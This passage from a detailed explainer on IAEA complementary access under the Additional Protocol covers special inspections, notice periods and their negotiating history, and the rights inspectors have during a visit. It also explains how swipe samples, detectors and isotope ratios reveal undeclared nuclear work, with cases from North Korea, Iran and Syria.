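In principle, the special inspection is the stronger tool, because inspectors can do much more once they are inside, but it is harder to use. The Agency must first consult the state and, in effect, tell it that its explanations are not good enough. In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA calls special inspections an important part of its legal authority but acknowledges that they "have not often been carried out". Romania invited one in 1992, after its revolution, to clarify the old regime's nuclear work.

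North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The Agency's samples from the plant at Yongbyon suggested several operations over several years, and so possibly more plutonium. US satellite images showed two undeclared places nearby that looked like stores for waste from these operations. Measuring that waste would have helped the Agency work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

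In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board supported Blix and called on North Korea to give access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never took place.

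In a booklet on strengthened safeguards, the IAEA cites events in North Korea and Iraq's secret programme as evidence that verification must also cover undeclared material. The North Korean case is weaker evidence that sampling under Article 5.c would have worked better. A government prepared to leave the NPT over access to two buildings would probably also have refused to let inspectors take swipe samples there. Samples from the surroundings might have confirmed what the buildings were for, but they would not have shown how much plutonium the waste represented.

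Article 5.c probably helps more in less extreme cases. Special inspections are so rare that the Board sees a request for one as an accusation. A visit under the Protocol can be one of many in a year, and the Secretariat can request it without claiming that the state's whole account has failed. The Agency has remained cautious about special inspections. In 2008, inspectors visited the remains of a suspected reactor at Dair Alzour in Syria, which had no Additional Protocol. Syria then refused further access, and the Agency did not request a special inspection.

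### Military sites

The model text gives a state no right to keep inspectors out by calling a place military, as North Korea did in 1993. Article 5.c covers "any location", and neither the Protocol nor paragraph 73 makes an exception for military sites. The United States wrote an exception into its own Protocol, which lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have accepted the model text have no such clause.

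Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 largely answers the argument that military bases are outside the Agency's authority because safeguards apply only to peaceful nuclear activities. It allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The state must inform the Agency, make an arrangement with it, and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The Agency has no right to classified knowledge of the military activity. A state that keeps nuclear material at a base without telling the Agency is therefore in breach whatever it uses the material for, and the Agency may need to take samples there to find out whether the state has done so.

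The constitutional argument is also weakest here because it was about private owners, and a government needs no one else's consent to open a base it owns. The government can still ask for managed access to hide sensitive things. The Agency also still needs a question about the declaration, so it has no general right to inspect military bases.

In practice, governments can resist such access for years. Iran, which was not applying the Protocol at the time, kept the Agency away from a building at its Parchin military complex from early 2012 until September 2015. Iranian staff then took samples there while the Agency monitored them. According to the Agency, Iran's extensive work at the location had by then seriously undermined verification.

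### An undeclared warehouse, from doubt to result

Suppose satellite images show a lorry unloading steel cylinders at a rented warehouse on an industrial estate. The cylinders are of a type used for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. The state has declared one enrichment plant, 60 kilometres away, and nothing at the warehouse. The dates below are invented and the 90 days for the laboratories are an assumption, but the 30 days for a reply come from IAEA guidance on requests for clarification.

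| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts compare the images with the declaration and find no match, which raises a question about whether it is complete |
| 5 | The Agency asks the state to explain |
| 35 | The state replies that the cylinders are empty scrap, bought by a metal dealer |
| 40 | The Agency finds no record that the plant has sold any cylinders, and gives written notice of a visit under Article 5.c |
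| 42 | Inspectors take swipes from the floor, the door handles and the cylinder valves, and soil from beside the loading bay |
| 132 | The laboratories report |
| 135 | If the question remains, the Agency requests a second visit with detectors |

If the samples contain only the uranium found in ordinary dust, they support the claim that the cylinders have never been filled. The Agency might then close the question, and would have to give the state the results within 30 days of establishing them.

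Particles of low-enriched uranium that match the plant's declared product are harder to interpret. They are equally consistent with the scrap dealer's account, since used cylinders keep some residue, and with a hidden stock of full cylinders. Inspectors may therefore come back and hold a detector against the steel, which would probably show within minutes whether there is much uranium inside. They could have done this on day 42, and the owner has had three months to move the cylinders.

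If the samples contain uranium enriched to 60% and the plant has only ever declared 5%, the original question about scrap hardly matters. The Agency would ask the state to account for the particles. It would also return to the warehouse and probably look for other places connected with it, and it could consider a special inspection.

The owner might refuse entry and a court might uphold the refusal. The state could then offer access to the neighbouring yard and the dealer's sales records. Clean soil from the yard would be weak evidence, because an intact cylinder does not leak. It would be better for the state to have the cylinders brought out and weighed in front of inspectors, since a full cylinder of the usual size holds about two tonnes of material.

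If the Agency thinks the state would use the 30 days to clear the warehouse, Article 4.d allows it to request access without first asking for an explanation. Inspectors could then be there within days of the images arriving, but the Agency may not draw any conclusion about the question until the state has had an opportunity to answer it.

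## Advance notice of 24 hours, two hours or less

Once the Secretariat has chosen a place and has a reason to go there, it must warn the state before inspectors arrive. Article 4.b of the Protocol sets the minimum warning:

- At least 24 hours is the general rule.
- At least two hours is enough for a place on a nuclear site, if the Agency seeks the visit in conjunction with a routine inspection, an ad hoc inspection or a design check on the same site, and asks for the shorter period.
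- Less than two hours is possible in that same situation "in exceptional circumstances".

The two-hour notice period applies only when inspectors are already on a site and want to see a place on that same site. A 2021 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy gives the notice as 24 hours, "or 2 hours if the IAEA is already on the site", but omits the condition that the place must be on that site too. If inspectors at an enrichment plant want to visit a parts factory across the road, outside the site boundary, the Agency must give 24 hours' notice. The same goes for a mine, an undeclared warehouse or a building on another nuclear site. The Congressional Research Service (2017) mentions the 24-hour period in connection with places the state has not declared, but that period also covers declared places, including sites where no inspection or design check is under way.

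The site boundary, which already decides whether inspectors need a question about the declaration, therefore also decides how quickly they can get in.

### Notice under the older agreement

| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Design check at a facility | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of the state's first report, or of changes since then | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
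| Routine inspection of plants (other than reactors) and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Other routine inspections, including those at reactors | One week |
| A portion of routine inspections, on the principle of random sampling | None |
| Special inspection | As promptly as possible after consulting the state |
| Complementary access, general rule | 24 hours |
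| Complementary access on a site during an inspection or design check | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

An engineering firm that has never held nuclear material can thus get less warning of complementary access than a power reactor gets of a routine inspection. This makes sense because a workshop can change its contents overnight, while a reactor's fuel assemblies are large, numbered objects that inspectors can count next week as well as today.

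The unannounced inspections in the table come from paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153. They are not a complete surprise, since the Agency should periodically tell the state the general periods in which to expect both announced and unannounced inspections. The United States told Committee 24 that inspectors in practice gave two hours' notice of unannounced inspections.

The table shows a weakness in the Protocol's two-hour rule. The rule applies only alongside another visit, which the state has usually known about for between a day and a week. A government hiding something in a building next to a reactor does not know whether inspectors will ask to see that building, but it knows when they will be on the site and could clear the building each time as a precaution. An unannounced inspection would remove this advantage. Rosenthal and colleagues note that neither the Protocol nor the negotiating record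 covers complementary access during an unannounced inspection, though they assume the two-hour rule would apply.

### How the committee arrived at these periods

On paper, the Agency's Statute, which governments negotiated in the 1950s, gives inspectors a much broader right of access "at all times" to places, data and people, as far as the safeguards arrangement requires. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005), a discussion among people who had shaped the two texts, the American negotiator Myron Kratzer recalled that the Soviet Union and many other governments would not accept that wording without more detail on how the Agency meant to inspect. Later documents set out how often inspectors could come and, eventually, how much warning they had to give.

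The Secretariat's first three drafts of the Protocol required no notice when inspectors were already at a place for an inspection or design check, and 24 hours otherwise. In July 1996 its staff defended the no-notice rule with the example of an inspector in a control room, accompanied by a local representative, who asks what is behind a door. They argued that it would be unreasonable to make the inspector wait 24 hours for the answer. They conceded that some notice was reasonable for an adjacent building that nobody used every day and that could not be opened at once.

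Governments worried that a state's escorts might have no right to enter a building that held no nuclear material, and would have to find someone who did. Belgium, Egypt, Germany and Japan proposed in writing at least 24 hours' notice in all cases. Argentina added that access to private property might take longer.

Positions diverged in October. Algeria asked for 36 hours' notice everywhere, and Egypt and Syria for 48. Taken literally, these demands would have conflicted with the unannounced inspections that the three states' own safeguards agreements already allowed. New Zealand, the United States, Finland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria opposed a 24-hour wait for inspectors who were already on the spot. The Netherlands accepted some notice if it was short and the inspectors did not have to leave the premises. Australia proposed 24 hours as the norm, with access within two hours if the Agency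 judged that a longer wait would defeat the purpose of the visit. The Secretariat explained that by "no notice" it had meant short notice, and that a maximum of two hours had worked in its field trials.

Germany broke the deadlock in January 1997 by proposing a text close to the final one. It set notice at 24 hours, which could drop to two hours "or even less" at the Agency's request for places on a site where inspectors were already working. Most speakers supported this, though several also wanted an Australian amendment that would make two hours the minimum. Brazil and Chile still doubted that 24 hours was enough. Chile's reason was that some places are outside the government's direct control.

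The Secretariat reported that in the field trials, inspectors already at a site reached the places they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. No delegation questioned this figure. The trials took place in states that had volunteered, so the figure is poor evidence of how a reluctant government would behave. It does show that arranging keys and escorts causes little delay when a government wants the visit to go ahead.

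The last argument was over the chairman's next draft, which let the Agency give no advance notice in exceptional circumstances. Japan accepted this on the understanding that it meant something like "hot pursuit", or "a clear and present danger" like the one that had existed in Iraq, and proposed the softer wording "may be less than two hours". South Korea wanted a very strict reading. The Secretariat accepted Japan's wording but found "hot pursuit" too dramatic. It said the exception also had to cover cases where an inspector saw something on a site that he or she did not understand and asked for an explanation and access.

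These readings differ widely, because inspectors often see things they do not understand but seldom chase a lorry. The Protocol does not define "exceptional circumstances", so the difference is unresolved, but Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the text and the record that the Agency alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. A state may complain afterwards that the Agency stretched the exception, but it has no right to refuse access while it argues the point.

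Late in the negotiations, Syria and Saudi Arabia asked for 48 or even 72 hours' notice, citing national procedures for admitting inspectors with their equipment. The chairman refused to reopen the 24-hour period because paragraph 83 of INFCIRC/153 already allowed inspections on 24 hours' notice.

### The written notice and the chance to explain

Article 4.c requires the Agency to give written notice, including the reasons for the visit and the activities that inspectors will carry out. An inspection notice under the older agreement includes the inspectors' names, the facilities and the period of the visit, but no reasons, because the agreement fixes the purposes of an inspection.

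The United Kingdom worried that a state could use the stated reasons to start a discussion and delay entry. Nothing in Article 4 pauses the notice period for such a discussion. For a building on a site, the reason can also be brief, because assuring the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities is enough. The list of activities is more of a problem, because a notice that mentions swipe samples could prompt the state to clean beforehand. The Agency can avoid this by routinely listing every activity the Protocol allows at that kind of place.

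The IAEA gives notice to the state, which must then alert whoever runs the building. In the United States, the U.S. Code requires the government to notify the owner or occupant as soon as possible after receiving the notice.

When the IAEA seeks access to resolve a question or inconsistency, Article 4.d normally requires it to ask the state for an explanation before giving notice. For a factory or laboratory outside a site, this request often gives more warning than the notice itself. A state that takes the usual 30 days to answer has had that long to prepare when the 24-hour notice arrives.

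As with the warehouse on the industrial estate, the Agency may skip this step if it considers that the delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit. It also decides whether circumstances are exceptional.

Under Article 4.e, inspectors may enter only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so they may have to wait much longer than the notice period. If the Agency gives 24 hours' notice at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon for a visit to a factory that works Monday to Friday, inspectors cannot enter until Monday morning, some 64 hours later. The Protocol does not specify whose working hours count. The natural choice is the hours of the place itself, and a plant that runs night shifts would then be open to inspectors at night.

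State officials may accompany the inspectors under Article 4.f, but may not delay or impede them by doing so. The older agreement has the same rule for inspections. In January 1997 the Netherlands warned that two hours or less might be too short to find an escort. If the state cannot find one in time, it bears the consequences, since waiting for an escort would be a delay the article forbids. In its guidance on unannounced inspections, the IAEA likewise acknowledges that states may find it hard to arrange escorts but maintains that it may inspect anyway.

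### Inspectors who can travel at once

A 24-hour notice period would be of little use if inspectors then had to wait for a visa. The IAEA points out in its guidance that requesting one before each visit would eliminate the element of surprise. Two further articles address this problem.

Article 11 concerns the designation of inspectors, meaning their clearance to inspect a particular state. Under INFCIRC/153, the Director General proposes an official and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The official is not designated until the state accepts, so a government can delay a designation by not replying. Under the Protocol, the Director General notifies the state once the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the official is considered designated unless the state rejects him or her within three months.

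Under Article 12, the state must issue the visa within one month of a request. The visa must allow multiple entries and exits, last at least a year, and be renewable for as long as the inspector remains designated. The older agreement required only that states grant visas "as quickly as possible".

A new inspector may wait more than four months before a first visit. The Protocol treats a registered letter as delivered after seven days, the state then has three months to reject the inspector, and the visa can take another month. After that, the inspector can board a plane the same day. The Agency needs enough designated inspectors for each state to cover illness, leave and other assignments.

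The state can still shrink the pool of designated inspectors. It may reject individuals without giving reasons, or later ask the Director General to withdraw a designation. In September 2023 Iran, which was not applying the Protocol, used its corresponding right under the safeguards agreement to exclude several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. The Director General condemned the decision but could not reverse it. If repeated refusals impede inspections, he can take the matter to the Board, but that is slow when inspectors want to visit the next day.

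### A two-hour request, hour by hour

In the earlier example of the research centre, inspectors at the reactor notice new ventilation on a store for spare parts. The centre works from 08:00 to 17:00. All times in the example are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Two inspectors begin a routine inspection at the reactor, which the Agency announced a week ago |
| 10:10 | One of them notices new ducts and a filter unit on the roof of the store. The state's escort does not know what they are for |
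| 10:30 | The inspectors hand the escort a written request to enter the store at 12:30, with the reason and the planned activities |
| 10:40 | The escort phones the national safeguards authority and the head of the centre |
| 11:00 | The authority asks for managed access, because a company keeps prototypes in one room |
| 11:20 | The storekeeper, who has the only key, sets off from home |
| 11:45 | The inspectors and the authority agree that staff may cover the prototypes |
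| 12:30 | The notice period ends and the inspectors go in with the escort |

The inspectors can stay at the centre while they wait. One can finish counting fuel while the other keeps the store's doors in view, as far as the site's safety rules allow. Article 6 permits inspectors to apply seals during a visit but gives them no clear right to seal the store before the visit begins, so they would need the state's consent to do that at 10:30.

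If the storekeeper arrived at 12:50, the inspectors would probably wait. The Secretariat promised the committee that it would apply the rules flexibly and follow a "best efforts" principle for obstacles like this. If nobody could find the key by mid-afternoon, the inspectors would have reason to suspect that the state was stalling, and the centre would do well to break the lock.

The time of day matters more than the key. If the inspector had noticed the ducts at 15:30, the two hours' notice would have ended at 17:30, after the centre had closed. Unless the state agreed to a late visit, the inspectors would have had to wait until 08:00 the next day, more than sixteen hours after the request.

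If the inspector had instead seen staff carrying drums from the store to a van at 10:10, the Agency could have asked to enter at once. This case comes close to Japan's "hot pursuit". The ducts alone would satisfy only the Secretariat's broader reading, but there is also less need for haste, because nobody can dismantle a ventilation system unnoticed in two hours.

Some national rules also have to be met within the notice period. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a licensed company to telephone it promptly if an IAEA representative arrives without notice, and to contact it within one hour about the visitor's credentials. The company must accept an electronic confirmation, so the check need not take long.

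### What a state could hide in the time

The table below gives rough judgements based on the size and weight of the items. It assumes that staff have practised and that no inspector is watching the door.

| In the building | Two hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and computers | Staff can remove them | Staff can remove them |
| Plutonium or enriched uranium in sealed containers | Staff can remove them | Staff can remove them |
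| One test centrifuge on a bench | Staff can probably remove it | Staff can remove it |
| A hundred centrifuges in operation | Too many to dismantle | Staff could remove some, leaving pipes and floor fixings |
| Hot cells, large tanks and ventilation ducts | They stay | They stay |
| Uranium particles on floors and in ducts | Cleaning removes some | Cleaning removes more, but rarely all |

Short notice is better at preserving evidence of production, which needs heavy equipment, than at catching a small hidden stock. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal, the significant quantity, take up about half a litre, so the most dangerous material in a building may also be one of the easiest to remove.

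Traces of uranium and plutonium last far longer than any notice period, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 has one of about 24,000 years. A state that wants to hide them can only remove, cover or dilute the particles. Laboratories can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, so a thorough cleaning has to reach cracks, filters and the undersides of pipes.

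Iran tried to hide evidence of nuclear work at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where it later admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas until 2002. It refused to let inspectors take samples there in June 2003, and when they returned in August, they found that it had considerably modified the building. In November, the Director General nevertheless reported to the Board that samples from the workshop contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. The Protocol would have given Iran two or 24 hours' notice, but it had months to alter the site.

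Israel bombed the suspected reactor at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007, and Syria then cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. Inspectors who took samples there in June 2008 still found particles of chemically processed uranium.

However, concealment can succeed with enough time and earth-moving equipment. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in June 2004. The inspectors' soil and vegetation samples contained no nuclear material. The Agency treated this as inconclusive, because the demolition would have made any material very hard to detect. Work on that scale takes weeks, and commercial satellites can photograph it.

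## What inspectors may do during a visit

Article 6 of the Protocol lists what inspectors may do. At every declared place they may look around, collect environmental samples and use radiation detectors. Other permitted activities depend on the kind of place.

| Activity | Building on a site, or decommissioned plant (6.a) | Mine, concentration plant or declared material (6.b) | Declared factory or laboratory off a site (6.c) |
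|---|---|---|---|
| Visual observation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiation detection and measurement devices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seals and similar devices | Yes | No | No |
| Counting items of nuclear material | No | Yes | No |
| Non-destructive measurements and sampling | No | Yes | No |
| Records | No | On the quantities, origin and disposition of the material | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards |
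| Other techniques | With the Board's agreement | With the Board's agreement | With the Board's agreement |
| Interviews, computer searches, copying files | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

At undeclared places, inspectors must take samples before they do anything else.

### What the lists leave out

Article 6 gives inspectors no right to read records in a building on a site. In the research centre's store for spare parts, for example, they may look at the new ducts, hold a detector against them and wipe them to collect dust. They cannot insist on seeing the purchase order, though it might be the quickest way to find out what the ducts are for. If the centre chooses not to show it to them, the Agency can ask the state to clarify its declaration and wait the usual 30 days for an answer.

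The gap probably exists because the older agreement already lets inspectors read the accounts of nuclear material at a plant, and a store without nuclear material has no such accounts. If inspectors found undeclared uranium in the store, the state would have to declare it, and the inspectors could then count and measure it under the older agreement.

Seals appear only in the list for sites and decommissioned plants. A seal is a uniquely marked tag or loop that inspectors fix to a door or container. Anyone can still open it, but not without leaving a trace. On a site, inspectors can seal a room while they wait for laboratory results, if the Subsidiary Arrangements specify the device. They have no right to do this at a factory elsewhere, even though its owner could clear a room just as easily.

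None of the lists includes interviewing people, searching computers or copying files. The corresponding paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 do not mention interviews either. Governments had already agreed to such a right in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets inspectors interview a facility's staff in the presence of state representatives. The UN Security Council went further in 2002, when it demanded that Iraq allow private interviews with anyone the inspectors chose.

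Inspectors can question people during a visit, but the Protocol does not oblige an employee to answer. An evasive answer may still count against the state, because it leaves the Agency's doubt unresolved. Under the US rule for commercial premises, *Scope and conduct of complementary access* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company briefs the inspectors for up to an hour before they start. It may use the briefing to introduce its key staff and describe what the site does.

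The same US rule lets a company present its records on paper, on microfilm or by computer, through the American officials who accompany the inspectors. Inspectors can see the records they are entitled to see this way, but the rule gives them no right to search the computer. A related US rule, *Inspection of records* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows copies to help inspectors read documents during the visit, but they may not take the copies away without authorisation.

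In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA expects states to provide "all requested records, reports and other information" in time to meet the objectives of the access. Read literally, this expectation goes beyond Article 6. But the guidance has no legal status, as its foreword states, so a state that refuses to show a purchase order for a building on a site can cite the treaty.

### Looking, counting and reading

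Visual observation is the simplest method and often the most informative. An inspector who knows what a reprocessing laboratory needs will notice thick walls, drains that lead to a tank, or manipulator arms behind a window. The inspector may also ask why a workshop has far more electrical power than its machines could use. The inspector compares the building with the state's description and with satellite images, and looks for rooms that are missing from the plan.

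The Protocol does not mention photographs. The US nuclear regulator's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IAEA inspections*, treats them as part of visual observation and requires licensed companies to let inspectors take them. Photographs let a specialist in Vienna identify a machine that the inspector did not recognise, and let the next team see whether anything has changed. However, the rule for commercial premises forbids inspectors to remove or transmit any photograph, document or sample without the consent of the accompanying officials. Article 6 of the Protocol has no such condition. The state may also cover sensitive objects before inspectors enter.

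Inspectors may count and measure nuclear material at places that hold it outside the ordinary accounts. They count drums and weigh some of them, much as Georgia Tech describes them doing to check a plant's logs on an ordinary inspection. "Non-destructive" measurements, such as weighing a drum or recording its radiation from outside, leave the material as it was. Sampling here means taking a little of the material itself for analysis, rather than wiping a surface for dust.

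Suppose a uranium concentration plant's records show that it made 500 tonnes of concentrate and shipped 380. The remaining 120 tonnes should fill 400 drums of 300 kilograms each, but inspectors count only 370. The missing 9 tonnes contain about 7.6 tonnes of uranium. An enrichment plant could turn that into weapons-grade uranium containing roughly 30 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 kilograms that the Agency treats as a significant quantity. The cause may well be poor bookkeeping, since the Protocol does not require detailed accounts at this stage of the fuel cycle, but the Agency would want to see the missing drums or their delivery notes.

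At a factory outside a site, the useful records cover production and shipping. If a workshop declares 3,000 centrifuge rotor tubes a year but the country's enrichment plant needs about 500, production records would show whether the workshop made 3,000, and shipping records would show where they went. If the records list 2,500 tubes delivered to a company the Agency has never heard of, inspectors have another place to ask about.

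The right to examine production and shipping records is less useful at a laboratory, which may produce and ship nothing. Article 6.c does not mention notebooks or experimental results. The U.S. Code excludes research, financial, pricing, personnel and patent data from inspection unless the Protocol requires access. The rule for commercial premises lets the leader of the accompanying officials make exceptions where access is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit.

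### How handheld detectors recognise uranium and plutonium

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and each of their isotopes (forms of the element that differ in mass) emits gamma rays of particular energies. Uranium-235 emits strongly at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and plutonium-239 has a useful emission at 414 keV. In a common type of handheld detector, a crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and the flash is brighter if the ray deposits more energy. The instrument sorts the flashes by brightness and compares the pattern with a stored library, so it can distinguish uranium from, for example, a medical isotope or the natural potassium in fertiliser.

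Inspectors can use the same line to measure enrichment. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that nearly all the 186 keV rays leaving a block of metal come from the outer two or three millimetres. If the block is thicker than that and fills the detector's view, the count rate doesn't depend on its size and is proportional to the share of uranium-235. Suppose a reference block enriched to 4.5% gives 900 counts a second. Each percentage point adds 200 counts a second, so a similar block that gives 1,000 is enriched to 5%. For uranium inside a steel cylinder, inspectors must correct for the rays that the wall absorbs.

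Shielding can easily hide uranium from a gamma-ray detector. Five millimetres of lead cut uranium-235's 186 keV line to about a thousandth of its strength. Plutonium is harder to hide because one of its isotopes, plutonium-240, also emits neutrons, which pass through lead. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal containing 6% of that isotope emit around half a million neutrons a second, whereas a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium metal emits only a few dozen. An inspector with a neutron detector has a fair chance of noticing the plutonium from across a room. Uranium in a lead box might give no reading, although finding such a box in a store for spare parts may make inspectors suspicious.

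### From a cotton cloth to the laboratory

Handling uranium or plutonium as powder, gas or solution nearly always leaves some particles behind, and inspectors take environmental samples to look for them. The method grew out of the Agency's work in Iraq in the 1990s. According to the IAEA, inspectors could not collect conventional samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped objects from the wreckage with cotton towels.

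The usual tool is now a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square. A sample goes through these steps:

1. The inspectors put on clean gloves and take check swipes before they start, to show whether they or their equipment are already contaminated.
2. One inspector wipes the chosen surface while another handles the bags and keeps the working area clean. A point sample comes from one spot, such as a valve, and a composite sample combines several surfaces.
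3. Each cloth goes into its own plastic bag, and the bags go into a larger one with the paperwork.
4. Staff carry the samples to the Agency's laboratories by hand or send them by secure transport.
5. The laboratory screens the samples for radioactivity, so that a heavily contaminated cloth does not spoil sensitive instruments, and replaces the details of origin with a code.
6. The Agency distributes the coded samples between its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and 16 qualified laboratories around the world.

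In January 1997 Algeria asked Committee 24 to require three samples each time, one for the Agency, one for the state and one as a control in case of accidental contamination or a dispute. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat replied that this was already its procedure, and the chairman kept such details out of the Protocol. A state can test its own sample and challenge the Agency's result. Brazil also wanted states to be able to send a representative to follow the analysis, but the Secretariat doubted that this was feasible, and nobody raised the idea again. Under the present system, a representative's presence would also reveal to the laboratory which state the sample came from.

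The IAEA reports that laboratories analyse more than 400 environmental samples a year on average, and that inspectors have collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. These figures include samples from ordinary inspections. Results can come quickly in urgent cases. Inspectors took samples at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 22 January 2023, and the Director General had reported the findings to the Board by the end of February.

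### Bulk analysis and single particles

Laboratories examine the samples in two ways, and the IAEA typically sends them for both at once. In bulk analysis, chemists process the whole cloth, usually by burning it to ash and dissolving the residue, then measure how much uranium and plutonium it contains and the average proportions of the isotopes. In particle analysis, an instrument finds individual uranium particles in the dust and measures each one separately. One such instrument fires an ion beam at a particle to knock atoms out of it, then separates the atoms with a magnet, which bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply.

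The Agency says its machines can detect less than a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) of uranium or plutonium in a sample. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly four picograms of uranium, or about nine billion atoms, which is enough to measure the uranium's enrichment.

A hypothetical example shows why both analyses are necessary. An inspector wipes a duct, and the cloth picks up 10,000 picograms of natural uranium in ordinary dust, along with five particles of uranium enriched to 60%, each containing four picograms of uranium.

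| On the cloth | Uranium (picograms) | Uranium-235 (picograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Dust, at the natural 0.71% | 10,000 | 71 |
| Five particles, at 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 10,020 | 83 |

Bulk analysis would give an average enrichment of 83 ÷ 10,020, or 0.83%. This is unusual because it is higher than natural uranium, but the average cannot identify the cause. About seventy particles of 5% uranium, a normal level for power reactor fuel, would have produced the same figure. Particle analysis could find the five particles and measure 60% in each, but it might miss them because the instrument has to locate them among a vast number of others. Bulk analysis is better at detecting very small total amounts, since it uses everything on the cloth.

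### What an isotope ratio reveals

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 wherever it is mined. A higher share means someone has enriched it, and a lower share means it is left over from enrichment, possibly in another country. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence suggests that at least some of the uranium has been in a reactor.

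The share of plutonium-240 in plutonium grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7%, and plutonium from ordinary power reactor fuel contains far more. A state that says it has only studied spent fuel from a power station would have trouble explaining plutonium particles with 5% plutonium-240.

The age of plutonium can matter as much as its grade. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the americium, which then builds up again from zero. If a sample holds r atoms of americium-241 for every atom of plutonium-241, it was last separated about 14.3 × log₂(1 + r) years ago. Ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16 correspond to one, two and three years.

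A state that claimed to have separated all its plutonium in a single operation would struggle to explain three different plutonium ages. Similar reasoning led the Agency to doubt North Korea's declaration in 1992. The method needs care because a swipe cloth carrying both old and new plutonium gives an age somewhere in between.

### False leads

Swipe sampling is sensitive enough to detect particles of nuclear material that reached a building without anyone having done nuclear work there. Inspectors might carry them in on their clothes from the last plant they visited, so they take check swipes. A laboratory might also contaminate a cloth, but the control sample or another laboratory's measurement should then differ. Atmospheric nuclear tests spread traces of plutonium around the world too, but in a recognisable mixture of isotopes.

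Samples are harder to interpret when equipment is second-hand. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Kalaye workshop and elsewhere in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. The Agency could not check this from the Iranian samples alone. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had come from, let the Agency examine centrifuge components and compare the particles on them with those from Iran. The Director General told the Board that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium.

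The Fordow samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had declared 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the centrifuges, and in May 2023 the Agency reported that it had no further questions at that stage. Particles can show that uranium reached a certain enrichment, but not how much there was or whether anyone intended it. To assess quantity and intent, the Agency relies on operating records, measurements of the stock and the state's explanation. It has no right to those records during complementary access to a building on a site.

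### Techniques that the Protocol does not name

The lists in Articles 6.a to 6.c each end with "other objective measures". This clause lets the Agency introduce a new technique without the state's consent, provided the technique has been shown to be technically feasible, the Board has agreed to its use, and the Agency has consulted the state.

INFCIRC/153 let inspectors use, without the Board's agreement, "other objective methods" that were technically feasible, and the Secretariat's first drafts of the Protocol took the same approach. Many governments thought the phrase too vague. Inspectors would now enter places other than nuclear plants, and one technique in the drafts, environmental sampling, was unfamiliar to most states.

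After the July 1996 meetings, Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain proposed that the Agency need the agreement of the state concerned to introduce a new technique. Slovakia worried that new equipment might harm health, the environment or property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states had to be familiar with a technique before they could trust its results. Syria and Brazil thought their laws might forbid some technologies.

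Germany proposed approval by the Board instead of mutual agreement, saying it was unacceptable for the Agency to use a measure in some states but not in others. Under mutual agreement, a state that expected a technique to expose it would have had good reason to withhold consent, so the Agency could have lost the use of its best tools where it needed them most. The Secretariat also said that Board approval would produce much greater uniformity. Belgium objected that the Board might make a decision affecting it in a year when it had no seat, and Germany replied that the Board's rules let other states take part in the discussion.

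The United States opposed both ideas. It wanted to keep the flexible older wording and pointed out that the Board had approved new techniques only twice under INFCIRC/153. Greece feared that the Board would waste time on technical details, and New Zealand feared that waiting for the Board would delay the Agency's work.

Two clarifications made the German proposal acceptable in January 1997. The Board would agree to a technique in general rather than approve each use, and "agreed" would mean that the Board had reviewed the technique without objection, so no formal decision was necessary. Belgium secured the requirement to consult the state. The United States has since written the rule on techniques into its domestic law in two ways. The nuclear regulator's version follows the Protocol, but the version for commercial premises allows only techniques to which the United States itself has agreed.

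It is less clear whether the Board must also agree to an established technique that Article 6 does not list. Ground-penetrating radar, which can find buried pipes and tanks, is not new, but it is neither visual observation nor radiation detection in the usual sense. The cautious course would be to ask the Board to agree to its use.

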